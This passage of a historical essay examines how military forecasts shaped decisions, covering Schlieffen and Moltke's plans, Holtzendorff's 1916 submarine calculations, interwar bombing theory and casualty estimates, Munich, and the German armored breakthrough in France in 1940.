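The Schlieffen plan is usually cited as proof that Germany expected a quick victory. Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, set it out in a memorandum of December 1905. German armies were to march through Belgium and the Netherlands, go around the French fortresses, and destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilization. They would then turn east against Russia, though nobody ever worked out how. The plan suited the conditions of 1905, when defeat by Japan and a revolution had left Russia weak. By about 1910, German intelligence could see that Russia was learning to mobilize faster.

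The military historian Terence Zuber argued in 1999 that Schlieffen never meant the memorandum as a war plan. It called for units that did not exist, and Schlieffen kept it among his private papers, so Zuber reads it as an argument for a larger army. Lieber drew on this work. Stein reports that much of the profession rejects Zuber's view, although the dispute brought new sources to light. Even if Zuber is wrong, the plan does not prove that Germany's leaders expected a short war, because a general who dreaded a long war would also have had good reason to plan for a forty-day campaign.

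A change Moltke made to the plan is better evidence of what he expected than any speech. He decided to leave the Netherlands neutral so that it could serve as a "windpipe" through which a blockaded Germany could import supplies. This would have been worth almost nothing in a war of forty days. Without Dutch territory, the German right wing had to squeeze through a narrow strip of Belgium where the fortress of Liège stood in the way, so Moltke had to plan to seize Liège at the very start of the war. He accepted this harder opening campaign in case the war was long.

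That insurance also made the July crisis more dangerous. Germany had to take Liège before the Belgians could prepare its defenses, so it could not mobilize and then wait while diplomats talked. Van Evera counts the attack on Liège among the preemptive moves he blames on the cult of the offensive, but Germany was in a hurry partly because Moltke feared the war might be long.

The Prussian War Ministry, which controlled supplies, expected a short war. Its officials thought modern economies were fragile, as Bloch had, but they concluded that whichever side lost the opening battles would give up. The ministry therefore blocked Moltke from building up long-term stocks, and Germany entered the war without them.

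Britain prepared for a war lasting years, at least after it had joined. Its small army was meant to help prevent a repeat of France's rapid defeat in 1870 while reinforcements assembled. Lord Kitchener, who became war minister in August 1914, expected at least three years of fighting and began raising a mass army that could not be ready until well into 1915. Morgan-Owen points out that this met little opposition. The navy ordered ships that could not enter service before the middle of 1915, and the government bought up sugar and insured merchant shipping. Most of these measures came after the declaration of war, so they are weaker evidence of what ministers expected while they were still deciding whether to fight.

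Overall, the evidence is against a general short-war illusion, but it does not show that the civilians who decided on war in Berlin shared Moltke's fears. Stein finds that they had approved the army's plans without having a coordinated plan for the war as a whole. Bethmann may really have expected a "brief storm." He was also so afraid of Russia that he wondered whether to plant new trees on his estate, since he thought the Russians would be there in a few years. If he thought peace would end that way, a longer war might still have seemed worth the risk.

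A mistaken belief about the war's length probably made Germany's decision to go to war easier, but there is no good evidence that Germany would have stayed at peace without it. The German army's hopes of defeating France depended on speed, planning and the quality of its troops rather than on a particular new weapon, although it had added heavy artillery after studying the fighting in Manchuria. Germany in 1914 fits O'Hanlon's argument less well than its place at the top of his list suggests.

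### Holtzendorff's five months

German leaders made a decision two years later that fits much better. By December 1916 Germany was suffering under a British blockade, and its admirals wanted *unrestricted* submarine warfare, in which submarines sink without warning any merchant ship sailing to or from Britain, including neutral ships. The German navy had launched its first submarine only in 1906, but its submarines had been attacking merchant ships since early in the war, so the technology was not strictly untested. But nobody had tried using submarines to make an industrial country surrender.

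In a 1916 memorandum, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of Germany's naval staff, promised Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, the head of the army's general staff, that Britain would have to ask for peace within five months if unrestricted submarine warfare began by February 1, 1917. Bankers, grain merchants and the economist Hermann Levy had helped him make the case, drawing on British newspapers, shipping registers and trade journals, as Herwig recounts in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*.

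Holtzendorff started from a British merchant fleet of about 20 million tons. He subtracted ships in military service, under repair, in coastal trade or on loan to allies, which left at most 8 million tons to supply Britain. Port statistics suggested only 6.75 million. Other countries' ships brought the total to about 10.75 million tons. He then compared five months of unrestricted warfare with five months of the limited campaign that Germany was already waging.

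| Effect over five months | Unrestricted | Limited |
|---|---|---|
| Ships sunk | 3.0 million tons (600,000 a month) | 2.0 million tons (400,000 a month) |
| Neutral ships frightened away | 1.2 million tons (two fifths of 3 million) | None counted |
| Total loss | 4.2 million tons | 2.0 million tons |
| Share of the 10.75 million tons | 39 percent | About 18 percent |

Holtzendorff expected more than half of the extra shipping loss from unrestricted warfare, 1.2 of 2.2 million tons, to come from frightened shipowners withholding their ships. He therefore insisted that attacks begin as soon as Germany announced the campaign, before Britain and the neutrals could make arrangements.

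The monthly figure for sinkings had a firmer basis. Naval planners had earlier forecast 631,640 tons a month, made up of 480,000 around Britain, 125,000 in the Mediterranean and 26,640 from mines, according to Admiral Reinhard Scheer's memoir, reprinted by War Times Journal. For the Mediterranean and the mines, they assumed that past averages would continue.

The claim that Britain would surrender depended on much weaker assumptions. Holtzendorff and his experts treated wheat as irreplaceable. They expected poor harvests in North America to force Britain to fetch it from as far away as Australia, which would tie up another 720,000 tons of shipping. They thought the British lacked the officials and the discipline for rationing, and that coal mines would close without Scandinavian timber to prop up their tunnels. Like the War Ministry before 1914, they thought of a modern economy as a precision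 machine that would break down once disturbed.

They also dismissed *convoys*, groups of merchant ships sailing together under naval escort, because convoys would move at the pace of their slowest ship and clog the ports. Holtzendorff also expected his submarine captains to welcome such large targets.

He admitted that the campaign would probably bring the United States into the war, and called this so serious that Germany should do everything to avoid it. But he reasoned that American troops could not cross the Atlantic in large numbers because there would be no ships to carry them, and that money could not replace ships. He expected that once Britain asked for peace, the Americans would go along with it and return to trading.

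The Kaiser, Bethmann and the military leaders approved unrestricted submarine warfare on January 9, 1917. Hindenburg had said the day before that he fully expected war with America and that "the situation cannot get any worse". The United States broke off relations on February 3 and declared war on April 6.

### Why the sinkings did not defeat Britain

The submarines sank almost exactly as much shipping as Holtzendorff had forecast. They averaged 629,862 tons a month for the first four months and 506,069 tons a month for the next two, or about 3 million tons in the first five months. But Britain had not asked for peace by August 1.

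Holtzendorff predicted the sinkings correctly but was wrong about nearly all the effects he expected them to have. Herwig describes how Britain adapted. Bakers mixed other flours with wheat, which saved about thirteen weeks' supply in 1917-18. County officials forced farmers to plow up about a million acres of grassland in 1917, and a similar area the next year. Builders put off new housing to free timber for the mines. The government also introduced mild rationing and took control of most imports.

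These changes made total tonnage a less reliable measure. Britain needed about 15,000 tons of grain a day, which four ships could carry. As long as the government put grain first, the country could lose many other cargoes without starving. Holtzendorff's experts had divided the sinkings by the whole supply fleet, as if every ton of shipping mattered equally. They also overlooked ships elsewhere that Britain could requisition, including neutral ones. Soon after the campaign began, Germany weakened its effect on neutral trade by agreeing to let the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries keep trading with Britain.

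Convoys did not get fully under way until the summer of 1917, so they cannot explain much of Britain's survival up to August 1, but they help explain why the submarines could not win afterward. Ships sailing together are much harder to find than the same number scattered across the ocean, and a submarine that does find them also meets their escorts. Of 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy, submarines sank only 393, or about one in 240. Regular convoys also made the ports more efficient, because officials knew when ships would arrive.

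Herwig blames the failure largely on the shortage of submarines. A 1914 naval study had estimated that a campaign around Britain would need at least 222, but Germany began with 111, of which about 32 were on patrol at any time. More submarines would have sunk more ships, and might have caused losses Britain could not adjust to. But the shortage cannot explain why Holtzendorff's forecast failed, because the submarines on patrol sank as much as he had said would be enough.

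A reasonable person in Berlin could have thought that unrestricted submarine warfare might succeed, though it was much less reasonable to guarantee success by August. When the American admiral William Sims reached London in April 1917, Admiral John Jellicoe, the professional head of the British navy, told him that the Germans would win unless Britain could stop the shipping losses, and that he saw no way to stop them.

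The campaign also had critics at the time. The sociologist Max Weber lobbied against it in March 1916, and the minister Karl Helfferich criticized Holtzendorff's calculations three times between August and December. Herwig notes that the critics mostly argued about the admiral's statistics. The navy could win an argument about tonnage, and that argument left less room to ask why losing 39 percent of its shipping would force a country to surrender.

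There is a good case that the forecast caused the decision. Bethmann called the submarines Germany's "last card" but thought their prospects favorable, and he agreed to the campaign mainly because of Holtzendorff's figures. Some other supporters would have backed it almost regardless of its chances of success, because they wanted revenge for the blockade or feared that Germany could not survive another winter of war.

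Even for them, the risk depended on how long the war would last. American hostility would do Germany little harm if Britain gave up by August 1917, but it could lose Germany the war if the fighting lasted into 1918. Moltke had spared the Netherlands in case the war was long, but Holtzendorff made no such allowance when he argued for accepting war with the United States.

Holtzendorff was right that the Americans would be slow to arrive. Only 225,000 of their soldiers had landed in France by the end of 1917. By the following summer, half a million were in the front lines and 10,000 more were arriving each day. Holtzendorff had arranged for German crews to disable the merchant ships stranded in American ports, but the Americans got many of them running again. Almost half of the 962,000 soldiers the US Navy escorted to France crossed in eighteen captured German ships.

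## The knock-out blow from the air, 1919 to 1945

Holtzendorff had hoped to make Britain surrender without beating its army. After 1918 a number of airmen thought they could do this to any country much faster, within days or weeks, by bombing its cities. Such an attack became known as the *knock-out blow*.

The idea rested on four claims: no defense could stop the bombers, deaths would rise in proportion to the weight of bombs, the survivors would panic, and their government would then have to make peace. The small raids of the First World War provided a little evidence about the first three claims but none about the fourth, since no government had ever made peace because of bombing.

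### Douhet's calculations

The Italian general Giulio Douhet set out the boldest version of the knock-out blow theory in *The Command of the Air* (1921). Like Bloch, he thought better firearms helped the defender on the ground. But aircraft could fly over the trenches, and Douhet believed the attacker had every advantage in the air.

He reasoned that an attacker could send his whole force against any one of, say, twenty targets, so the defender would need an equal force at each, or twenty times as many aircraft. This is true only if the defender cannot learn the bombers' target in time to meet them. That was a fair assumption in 1921, but by 1940 British radar could detect approaching raids, so the same fighters could protect many targets.

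Douhet calculated that ten aircraft carrying two tons of bombs each could destroy everything in a circle 500 meters across. By that calculation, a force of a thousand bombers could destroy fifty such areas a day with half its aircraft flying. He expected the population to rise up and demand peace before its army and navy had mobilized.

Douhet had little evidence of how civilians behave under bombing. He described a panic at Brescia, where a mourner at a funeral for bombing victims mistook a bird for an enemy plane. He also estimated that 32 raids had dropped about 75 tons of bombs on the town of Treviso. The first raid killed 30 people and wounded 50, and then the inhabitants left. That is about one casualty per ton. Douhet argued that the same bombs dropped in a single day would have killed nearly everyone, and he may have been right about a surprise attack on a crowded town. But Treviso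 also showed that people leave a town when it is bombed.

### Trenchard, Mitchell and the American school

Hugh Trenchard commanded the British bombers that attacked Germany in 1918, and then led the Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s. In a dispatch of December 1918, reprinted in *The Pre-History of Royal Air Force Area Bombing, 1917-1942*, he put the "moral effect" of bombing at twenty times its material effect. He gave no measurements to support the ratio. His force had dropped only 550 tons of bombs in five months, two fifths of that on airfields. He explained that he had spread his attacks over many towns because he could not destroy any one of them. He had little physical damage to report, so he had to rest much of his case on morale.

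In papers for the government in 1921 and 1922, the Air Ministry said it expected three weeks or a month of continuous bombing to leave a population demoralized and dangerous. It thought that public pressure might finally force a government to seek peace.

By 1928 Trenchard was making more careful claims. He wanted to paralyze the enemy's munitions factories and transport from the start of a war, but wrote that he did not mean "that the Air by itself can finish the war" against a major power. He also rejected bombing a city solely to terrorize its people, but accepted attacks that would frighten munitions workers away from their factories. He therefore fits the theory of the knock-out blow less well than his famous ratio suggests.

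The American general Billy Mitchell made claims similar to Douhet's in *Winged Defense* (1925), according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026). But the strategist Bernard Brodie thought the two men quite different. The introduction to a reprint of Douhet's *Command of the Air* quotes him as calling Mitchell's thinking "tactical rather than strategic".

In the 1930s instructors at the US Army's Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama developed another theory, that bombers could paralyze a country by hitting a small number of carefully chosen points, because a modern economy depends on a few services such as electricity, transport and oil. *Vital and Vulnerable* summarizes lectures in which one instructor, Muir Fairchild, argued that bombing civilians directly was unethical and less effective.

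The instructors still hoped to break the enemy's will. Venable's *The Strategic Triangle* shows that they expected the loss of these services to demoralize the population, but struggled to explain how this would change the government's policy. Several of them wrote AWPD-1, the American air plan of July 1941, which listed 154 targets to destroy in six months, with electricity first. The plan needed bombers that could reach Germany in daylight and hit individual factories.

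### Fifty casualties per ton

Britain tried to estimate what a knock-out blow would do to London. Richard Titmuss traced these estimates in the official history of Britain's wartime social policy, beginning with *The Expected Attack* (1950).

During the First World War, German aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 per ton. Of these, 1,413 died. British forces lost about that many men every three days, based on the average of 486 deaths a day given in *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015).

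The ratio was much higher in crowded London, at 52 casualties per ton of bombs for sixteen night raids and 121 for two day raids. These eighteen raids involved a total of about 128 aircraft. In 1924 the Air Staff used them to estimate 50 casualties per ton for densely populated areas, a third of them fatal.

Officials then multiplied this figure by ever larger forecasts of the tonnage of bombs an enemy would drop. In 1922 they forecast 75 tons a day, and in 1934 they forecast 150. In 1937 the Air Staff assumed that Germany would soon have 1,710 bombers able to drop 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for attacks on France, then made further deductions for British defenses, bad weather and accidents, which left 644 tons a day.

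That year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, considered how to compensate the victims of a sixty-day attack. It assumed 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured. At 50 casualties per ton, this corresponds to about 600 tons a day:

50 casualties per ton × 600 tons a day × 60 days = 1,800,000 casualties

Other departments adopted the multiplier. In *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss describes how the Ministry of Health used it to calculate that Britain might need 1 million to 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered mass burials, because coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month. A committee of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which implied three to four million cases in six months.

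By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton of bombs came from. The next year, the department in charge of air-raid precautions raised it to 72, relying on reports from the Spanish Civil War that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50, later 72 | 15 to 20 in night raids |
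| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in two weeks | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Civilians killed in Britain | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Civilians injured in Britain | 1.2 million in sixty days | About 235,000 in the whole war |

A shortage of bombs can explain at most part of the difference between the forecast and actual casualties. Germany dropped about 71,000 tons on Britain during the war, according to Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress*, roughly twice the 36,000 tons implied by the sixty-day forecast. At 50 casualties per ton, this would have caused 3.55 million casualties, but there were 295,000.

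Part of that twelvefold gap arose because the forecasters had devised the multiplier for crowded areas, and many bombs fell elsewhere. But even in large cities the multiplier was about three times too high. Shelters, evacuation and the decision to generalize from so few raids account for some of the error. Day raids caused about 50 percent more casualties per ton than night raids, but the German switch to night bombing explains little because the prewar figure was already based on night raids. Better evidence on what high explosive does to buildings and people would have helped, but the government had been unwilling to pay for the research.

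Officials overestimated how many people bombing would kill, and issued a million burial forms in April 1939, but they underestimated how many it would make homeless. For every civilian killed, bombs drove about 35 people out of their homes, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless for at least a time.

The expected panic did not come either. Psychiatrists found their consulting rooms deserted, according to a review of Titmuss in The Spectator (1950), and officials had to coax people into leaving the cities. People might have behaved differently if the full forecast weight of bombs had fallen in the first two weeks of the war. Germany did not begin its mass attacks on London until September 1940, after Britain had spent a year preparing.

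A hospital planner could reasonably use a high figure, since too many beds are better than too few. But a worst case is a misleading estimate for a cabinet deciding whether to fight. Titmuss noticed that people who received these figures sometimes treated a possibility as a fact.

### Finding the target and hitting it

The RAF found bombing much harder than its prewar doctrine suggested. It tried attacking German industry by day in 1940, lost too many aircraft, and switched to night raids. Returning crews reported that they were hitting their targets.

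In the summer of 1941 the civil servant David Butt checked these reports against more than 600 photographs that bombers took during raids in June and July. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The proportion was two in three over the French ports but one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's hazy industrial center. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon.

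Even these figures overstated the bombers' accuracy. A circle with a radius of five miles covers nearly 80 square miles, and Butt's ratios left out crews who had not claimed to attack. The RAF could have used his simple method earlier, but it had relied on reports from crews who could not see well enough to recognise their mistakes.

The RAF responded mainly by choosing bigger targets. It had already begun to favor attacks on morale, and from 1942 it concentrated on whole cities, which its crews could find. Better navigation later let it return to industrial targets with good results.

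The Americans expected to do better by day with the Norden bombsight, a mechanical computer that calculated when to release the bombs. Before the war, selected crews had bombed so accurately on practice ranges that people spoke of hitting a pickle barrel. Over Europe, only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, an area of 72 acres, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). Accuracy improved during the war, and the share reached 70 percent in February 1945.

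The sight was only part of the problem. Cloud and smoke hid the targets, anti-aircraft fire discouraged long, steady approaches, and many crews had trained in a hurry. German fighters forced the bombers to fly in formation, so their bombs fell in a wide pattern that no small factory could fill. The range trials had measured what a skilled crew could do with the sight when nobody was shooting at it. (Guided bombs come up in "Precision weapons and the hope of paralyzing an enemy, 1991 to 2006".)

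German fighters also disproved the belief that well-armed bombers could protect themselves. On August 17, 1943, the Americans sent 200 bombers to Schweinfurt, where factories made about half of Germany's ball bearings, and lost 36. On October 14 they sent 228 and lost 62, with another 138 damaged. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, had warned in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Most of the bombers did reach Schweinfurt, but no air force could keep losing a quarter of them on each raid. After the October raid, the Americans stopped flying deep into Germany until long-range fighters could escort them.

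### Production and morale in Germany

The Strategic Bombing Survey's staff of over a thousand inspected several hundred German factories and cities, examined captured records and questioned thousands of people. They could not visit targets in the area held by the Soviet army.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that the Schweinfurt raids had cut ball-bearing output there to 35 percent of its earlier level by September 1943. The Germans then used up stocks, redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings, and spread production across smaller sites. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably reduced essential war production. Aircraft factories recovered too. The German air force accepted 15,596 aircraft in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944, the year of the heaviest attacks on the industry.

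Production rose despite the bombing, but it might have risen faster without the raids, so the Survey also looked at ten bombed cities in detail. Before the autumn of 1944, their output usually fell moderately after a raid and largely recovered within a few weeks. Most factories stood on the edges of the cities, away from the worst damage. Germany also had spare machines and labor, because its leaders had planned for a short war and had not fully mobilized the economy. Like Holtzendorff, the bombing theorists had underestimated how far an industrial country could adapt.

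The theorists were half right about morale. The Survey's interviews in western and southern Germany showed that bombing made people lose faith in victory and in their leaders. Most of all, they wanted the war to end. But they kept working and did not overthrow the government. The Survey attributed this largely to the power of a police state. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the British, who were free to complain, had not forced their government to make peace either.

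A shortage of bombs does not explain why the theory failed. The Air Staff had feared that Germany might drop 3,500 tons on London in the first day. A minister later told Parliament that the heaviest German attack on Britain in one night was 1,200 tons, but that the RAF had dropped 5,500 tons on Germany in one night (Hansard, 1948). The raids on Hamburg in July and August 1943 came closest to a knock-out blow, destroying about a third of the city's houses. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that more attacks like these might end the war quickly. Other cities suffered terribly afterward, but none of the later raids shocked Germany as much, and the war went on for another 21 months.

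### The case for the bombers

Bombing eventually did great damage to the German war effort. In May 1944 the Americans began a sustained bombing campaign against the German plants that made oil from coal. The plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September, and the German air force had to cut pilot training. In early 1945 the German army massed 1,200 tanks against a Soviet bridgehead on the Vistula, but the tanks ran out of fuel and Soviet forces overran them.

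The plant at Leuna shows how much effort this took. German workers had it partly running again about ten days after the first attack. The Allies attacked 21 more times, dropping more than 18,000 tons of bombs in all, and kept the plant's output to an average of 9 percent of capacity.

Attacks on railways and canals did even more harm, because the economy ran on coal and the coal could no longer be transported. German freight car loadings fell from about 900,000 in one week of August 1944 to 214,000 in one week of March 1945. The Survey called these attacks the decisive blow to the economy.

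The bombers also tied down German fighters, guns and workers that the army needed elsewhere. As many as 350,000 men were repairing and dispersing the oil plants. When German fighters came up to defend the factories in early 1944, American escorts shot down experienced pilots faster than the Luftwaffe could replace them. By German accounts, it had only 80 operational aircraft to oppose the Allies on the day they landed in Normandy.

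All this supports the American theory better than Douhet's. Oil and transport were weak points. According to the Survey, electricity was another, and planners left it alone because they wrongly believed Germany could easily reroute its power. But the instructors in Alabama had expected a few precise attacks to produce results in months. The campaign took years and 2.7 million tons of bombs, and almost 160,000 American and British airmen died. Allied armies were also advancing from both sides, so bombing never had to win the war alone. The Survey concluded that Allied air power was decisive in western Europe, which can be true even though the knock-out blow failed.

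These beliefs influenced how Britain and the United States fought the Second World War and what they spent their money on, but none of them caused the war.

### Air fear and Munich

In 1938 the same theory made Britain and France less willing to go to war. Hitler was demanding the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, which France had promised to defend. At Munich in September, Britain and France agreed to let him take it.

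The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told his cabinet a few days before the conference that he had flown home over London imagining a German bomber on the same course. Since December 1937 officials had been discussing a police request for 17,000 soldiers to control the crowds expected to flee the capital. In France the head of the air force, General Joseph Vuillemin, returned from a carefully staged tour of Germany in August and warned that his force would be destroyed within two weeks.

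In 1934 Winston Churchill told Parliament that continuous bombing would drive at least three or four million people out of London. His warning helped shape the fears of ministers, who, he later wrote, "had to imagine the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London".

The British overestimated the German air force. The Survey found that its leaders had built it mainly to support fast campaigns on land. In 1938 it also had none of the bases in France and Belgium from which it bombed London two years later. British airmen may have assumed that the Germans shared their own theory. A 1922 Air Ministry paper had stated that an enemy's air tactics would resemble Britain's.

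Few people questioned the general picture, but the member of Parliament Austin Hopkinson said in 1937 that fighting in the air was more likely to save civilization than to destroy it. J. M. Spaight, in *The Bomber Saves Civilization*, thought that not one person in a thousand would have agreed with Hopkinson.

Historians generally treat the fear of bombing as one of several reasons for Munich, and differ over its importance. Chamberlain thought that Hitler's aims were limited and that the Sudeten Germans had a real grievance. His military advisers told him that nobody could stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia. Canada, Australia and South Africa did not want to fight over it, and memories of 1914-18 made war repugnant to many voters. Chamberlain would probably have looked for a settlement even if he had known the true casualty rate per ton of bombs. In terms of the Arland example,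 the forecasts made war look far worse, but the other reasons may have been enough on their own to keep Britain at peace.

Later events also suggest that the fear of bombing was not decisive by itself. In March 1939 the Air Ministry raised its forecast to 700 tons of bombs a day for the first two weeks. That month Hitler occupied most of what remained of the Czech lands, and Britain promised to defend Poland. Britain declared war in September, when officials still expected at least 50 casualties per ton. It had more modern fighters and better radar by then, which may have made the risk easier to accept, but ministers had also stopped believing that Hitler would keep an agreement. Their mistaken belief about bombing probably helped to delay the war by a year but did not prevent it.

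## Tanks, and why Germany won in France in 1940

Germany defeated France in six weeks in May and June 1940, after failing to do so in four years of the First World War. Many people credited the tank. That could mean that the Germans had better tanks, a better doctrine for using them, or a campaign plan that sent the tanks to the right place. The Germans were unsure which of these had mattered, and when they invaded the Soviet Union a year later, they relied on the method that had apparently won in France.

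### What each army expected of tanks

By 1918 the British army had learned to attack with artillery, infantry and tanks together. Colonel J. F. C. Fuller and Captain Basil Liddell Hart, the best-known British writers on tanks, wanted to replace this difficult teamwork with forces made almost entirely of tanks. The political scientist Kendrick Kuo argues in his dissertation, *Military Magic*, that the army adopted much of their program and was worse for it.

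Fuller and Liddell Hart expected the next great war to open with a battle between the opposing tanks, which the infantry and artillery would watch as "interested spectators". The winner's tanks would then drive into the enemy's rear, wreck his headquarters and communications, and throw his army into confusion. Fuller compared making tanks work with infantry to yoking a tractor to a draft horse. He claimed that one of his new divisions would be worth at least four existing ones in a great war. This was attractive to the British army, whose budget was shrinking while it policed a quarter of the world's land.

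Heinz Guderian, the German officer who did most to promote tank divisions, also wanted tanks to lead the attack, but he wanted the same division to include infantry, artillery and engineers with vehicles that could keep up. Kuo describes the German army as more cautious than its reputation. It mostly used engines and radios to speed up methods it had developed by 1918, in which small groups of infantry slipped past strongpoints and left them to other troops.

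The French army drew a different lesson from 1918. It expected firepower to dominate the battlefield, so it wanted tanks to help the infantry advance in short, carefully planned steps under cover of artillery. Colonel Charles de Gaulle proposed a professional armored force in 1934, but the army rejected the idea. The French cavalry still built mechanized divisions that combined tanks with motorized infantry and artillery, much like the ones Guderian wanted.

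### What the British trials could show

In 1927 the British army formed the Experimental Mechanized Force, the world's first fully mechanized combat brigade. In that year's main exercise, it had to seize high ground before an infantry division and a horse cavalry brigade could get there. The infantry marched through the night and arrived first. The following year the same infantry division, now with a tank company and more artillery, fought the mechanized force and a cavalry brigade to a stalemate.

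A larger trial in 1934 combined a tank brigade with infantry and artillery. The force had three days to break through and destroy the enemy's supply and command centers. Its opponents sent motorized units behind it, blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns, and defeated it.

These exercises were a reasonable test of vehicle reliability and of how well a commander could control vehicles on the move, but a poor test of anti-tank guns, because colored flags stood in for the guns. Liddell Hart objected that flags were "cheap to provide and easy to wave", while a real army could afford only so many guns. His objection was fair, but the tanks also faced no real shells. The exercises also could not test his central claim, that tanks attacking an army's rear would paralyze it, because the officers in the headquarters under attack knew they would not be killed.

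The defeats also did not show that tanks were useless. Major General John Burnett-Stuart, who directed the exercises, said he had planned those of 1928 to bring out the force's limitations. Many of the vehicles were unsuitable, and a single experimental medium tank could cost more than the army's yearly budget for tank experiments.

This made it easy to explain away bad results, much as officers before 1914 had blamed failed assaults on too few guns. Liddell Hart concluded from the 1928 exercises that the force needed a higher proportion of tanks. The Royal Tank Corps blamed the 1934 defeat on the force's commander, George Lindsay, who had favored the more balanced division, so the army chose to favor the all-tank brigade championed by his colleague Percy Hobart. Britain's last prewar design for an armored division had only one infantry battalion, while four became standard during the war.

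### The tank forces of May 1940

France and its allies had many more tanks than Germany. They had 4,204, including 330 still on their way from Britain, according to figures from the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser reproduced on the blog Chris Intel Corner (2013). The Germans used about 2,400, according to World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch*.

| | Germany | France and its allies |
|---|---|---|
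| Tanks | About 2,400 | About 4,200 |
| Typical guns | Machine guns or a 20 mm gun on more than half | At least 37 mm on most |
| Thickest armor | 30 mm | 60 mm on the French Char B |
| Men in the turret | Three in the Panzer III and IV | One in most French tanks |
| Radios | A receiver in most tanks | None in many French tanks |
| Organization | Ten panzer (armored) divisions | About half the French tanks in battalions that supported infantry |

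The first three rows favor the Allies, but the next two show why gun size and armor are a poor measure of a tank. The commander of a typical French tank had to direct the driver, watch the battlefield, and load, aim and fire the gun by himself. Without a radio, he also had to follow signal flags or climb out to get new orders. Tank Archives' *Colossus on Clay Feet* (2021) even blames the French defeat on the tanks themselves.

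That goes too far, because the French tanks did well when they fought in large numbers under commanders who knew how to use them. On May 13, near Hannut in Belgium, French armored units briefly had the advantage over two panzer divisions, though many of the German tanks there were light. The Germans lost 839 tanks in the whole campaign, about a third of the number they started with, so their armor could not have kept up this kind of fighting for long.

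### Across the Ardennes and the Meuse

The German plan was only a few months old. The army had first intended to attack through central Belgium, where the French commander, General Maurice Gamelin, also planned to send his best troops. Bad weather delayed the attack. Then in January 1940 a small German plane carrying secret plans crash-landed at Mechelen-sur-Meuse in Belgium.

The Germans now turned to a riskier plan that General Erich von Manstein had urged for months. A weaker force would attack the Netherlands and Belgium to draw the Allies north, while most of the tanks crossed the wooded hills of the Ardennes. The tanks would then force a crossing of the Meuse around Sedan and drive to the English Channel behind the Allied armies. In the interview *Germany's new form of war*, the historian Adam Tooze notes that the high command had earlier rejected this plan as too dangerous. In *Germany's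 Defeat of France in 1940*, Frankel counts the plane crash among the trivial events that decided the campaign.

The captured papers strengthened Gamelin's belief that the main attack would come through Belgium. He committed his best divisions there, along with an army he had earlier kept in reserve, so he had nothing comparable left to send to Sedan.

Germany attacked on May 10. General Ewald von Kleist led two panzer corps and a motorized infantry corps into the Ardennes, where their vehicles jammed the narrow roads for miles. Allied aircraft could have badly damaged these columns but hardly attacked them. French commanders had long thought the Ardennes nearly impassable for a modern army and assumed the Germans would need a week or more to bring up enough artillery to cross the Meuse.

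In a passage from Frieser quoted by MilPub (2010), Johann von Kielmansegg, a supply officer with the leading panzer division, recalled that nobody had written instructions for such an operation. The division had to reach the Meuse in three days, and it improvised whatever that required.

Guderian, who commanded the leading corps, attacked across the river at Sedan on May 13 without waiting for most of his artillery. His infantry and engineers crossed in rubber boats under fire, because tanks could not cross until the engineers had built a bridge. German aircraft bombed the French for most of the day. Kleist had ordered one massive air attack, but the air commander followed Guderian's earlier plan for continuous attacks, which kept French gunners in their shelters for hours. General Charles Huntziger, whose army held Sedan, refused to give his troops air cover.

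One of Guderian's three divisions crossed the river in strength, and the other two barely got across. That evening French gunners behind Sedan heard that German tanks were approaching, and many fled, although no German tank had yet crossed the river.

The French had a chance to destroy the bridgehead that night, while it held only infantry. But the nearest reserves did not attack until the next morning, when German tanks were crossing to meet them. A stronger force under General Jean Flavigny, which included heavy tanks, arrived later on May 14. He had orders to seal off the German advance with a defensive line and to attack toward Sedan as soon as possible. Frieser's *The war in the West, 1939–1940* (2015) describes these orders as contradictory, since tanks spread along a line cannot also attack as a mass. Flavigny spread his tanks out, which gave the Germans another day.

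That afternoon, Guderian risked turning two divisions west toward the Channel before the bridgehead was secure, leaving only a small force to guard it against attack from the south. His superiors feared a counterattack on his lengthening flank and ordered him to halt. He then continued his advance, calling it a "reconnaissance in force", as Jennings (2024) recounts in *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France*. Extra truck units carrying 4,800 tons of supplies for Kleist's force helped him keep moving. German tanks reached the Channel coast on May 20, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

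### What won the campaign

In *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013, first published in German in 1995), Frieser argues that the German victory was not inevitable and that Germany had no master plan for *blitzkrieg*, or lightning war. German officers greatly respected the French army, and most expected another war of attrition. People began to describe blitzkrieg as a secret German method only after the campaign had succeeded.

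German arms production supports Frieser's view that the campaign was improvised. Tooze points out that in December 1939 Hitler gave priority to tripling ammunition output, which suited a long artillery war, and did not ask for more tanks. HistoryNet's review of Frieser's book, *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, complains that a fast, daring campaign that bewildered the enemy "kind of sounds like blitzkrieg". Frieser and the reviewer can both be right, because officers can improvise a campaign from methods they have practiced for years.

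The historian Ernest May put more weight on French intelligence failures. In *Strange Victory*, he showed that the French had no proper staff for analyzing intelligence reports and discounted signs that the German attack would come through the Ardennes. He thought that if they had foreseen it, Germany might have lost, and French troops might even have paraded through Berlin.

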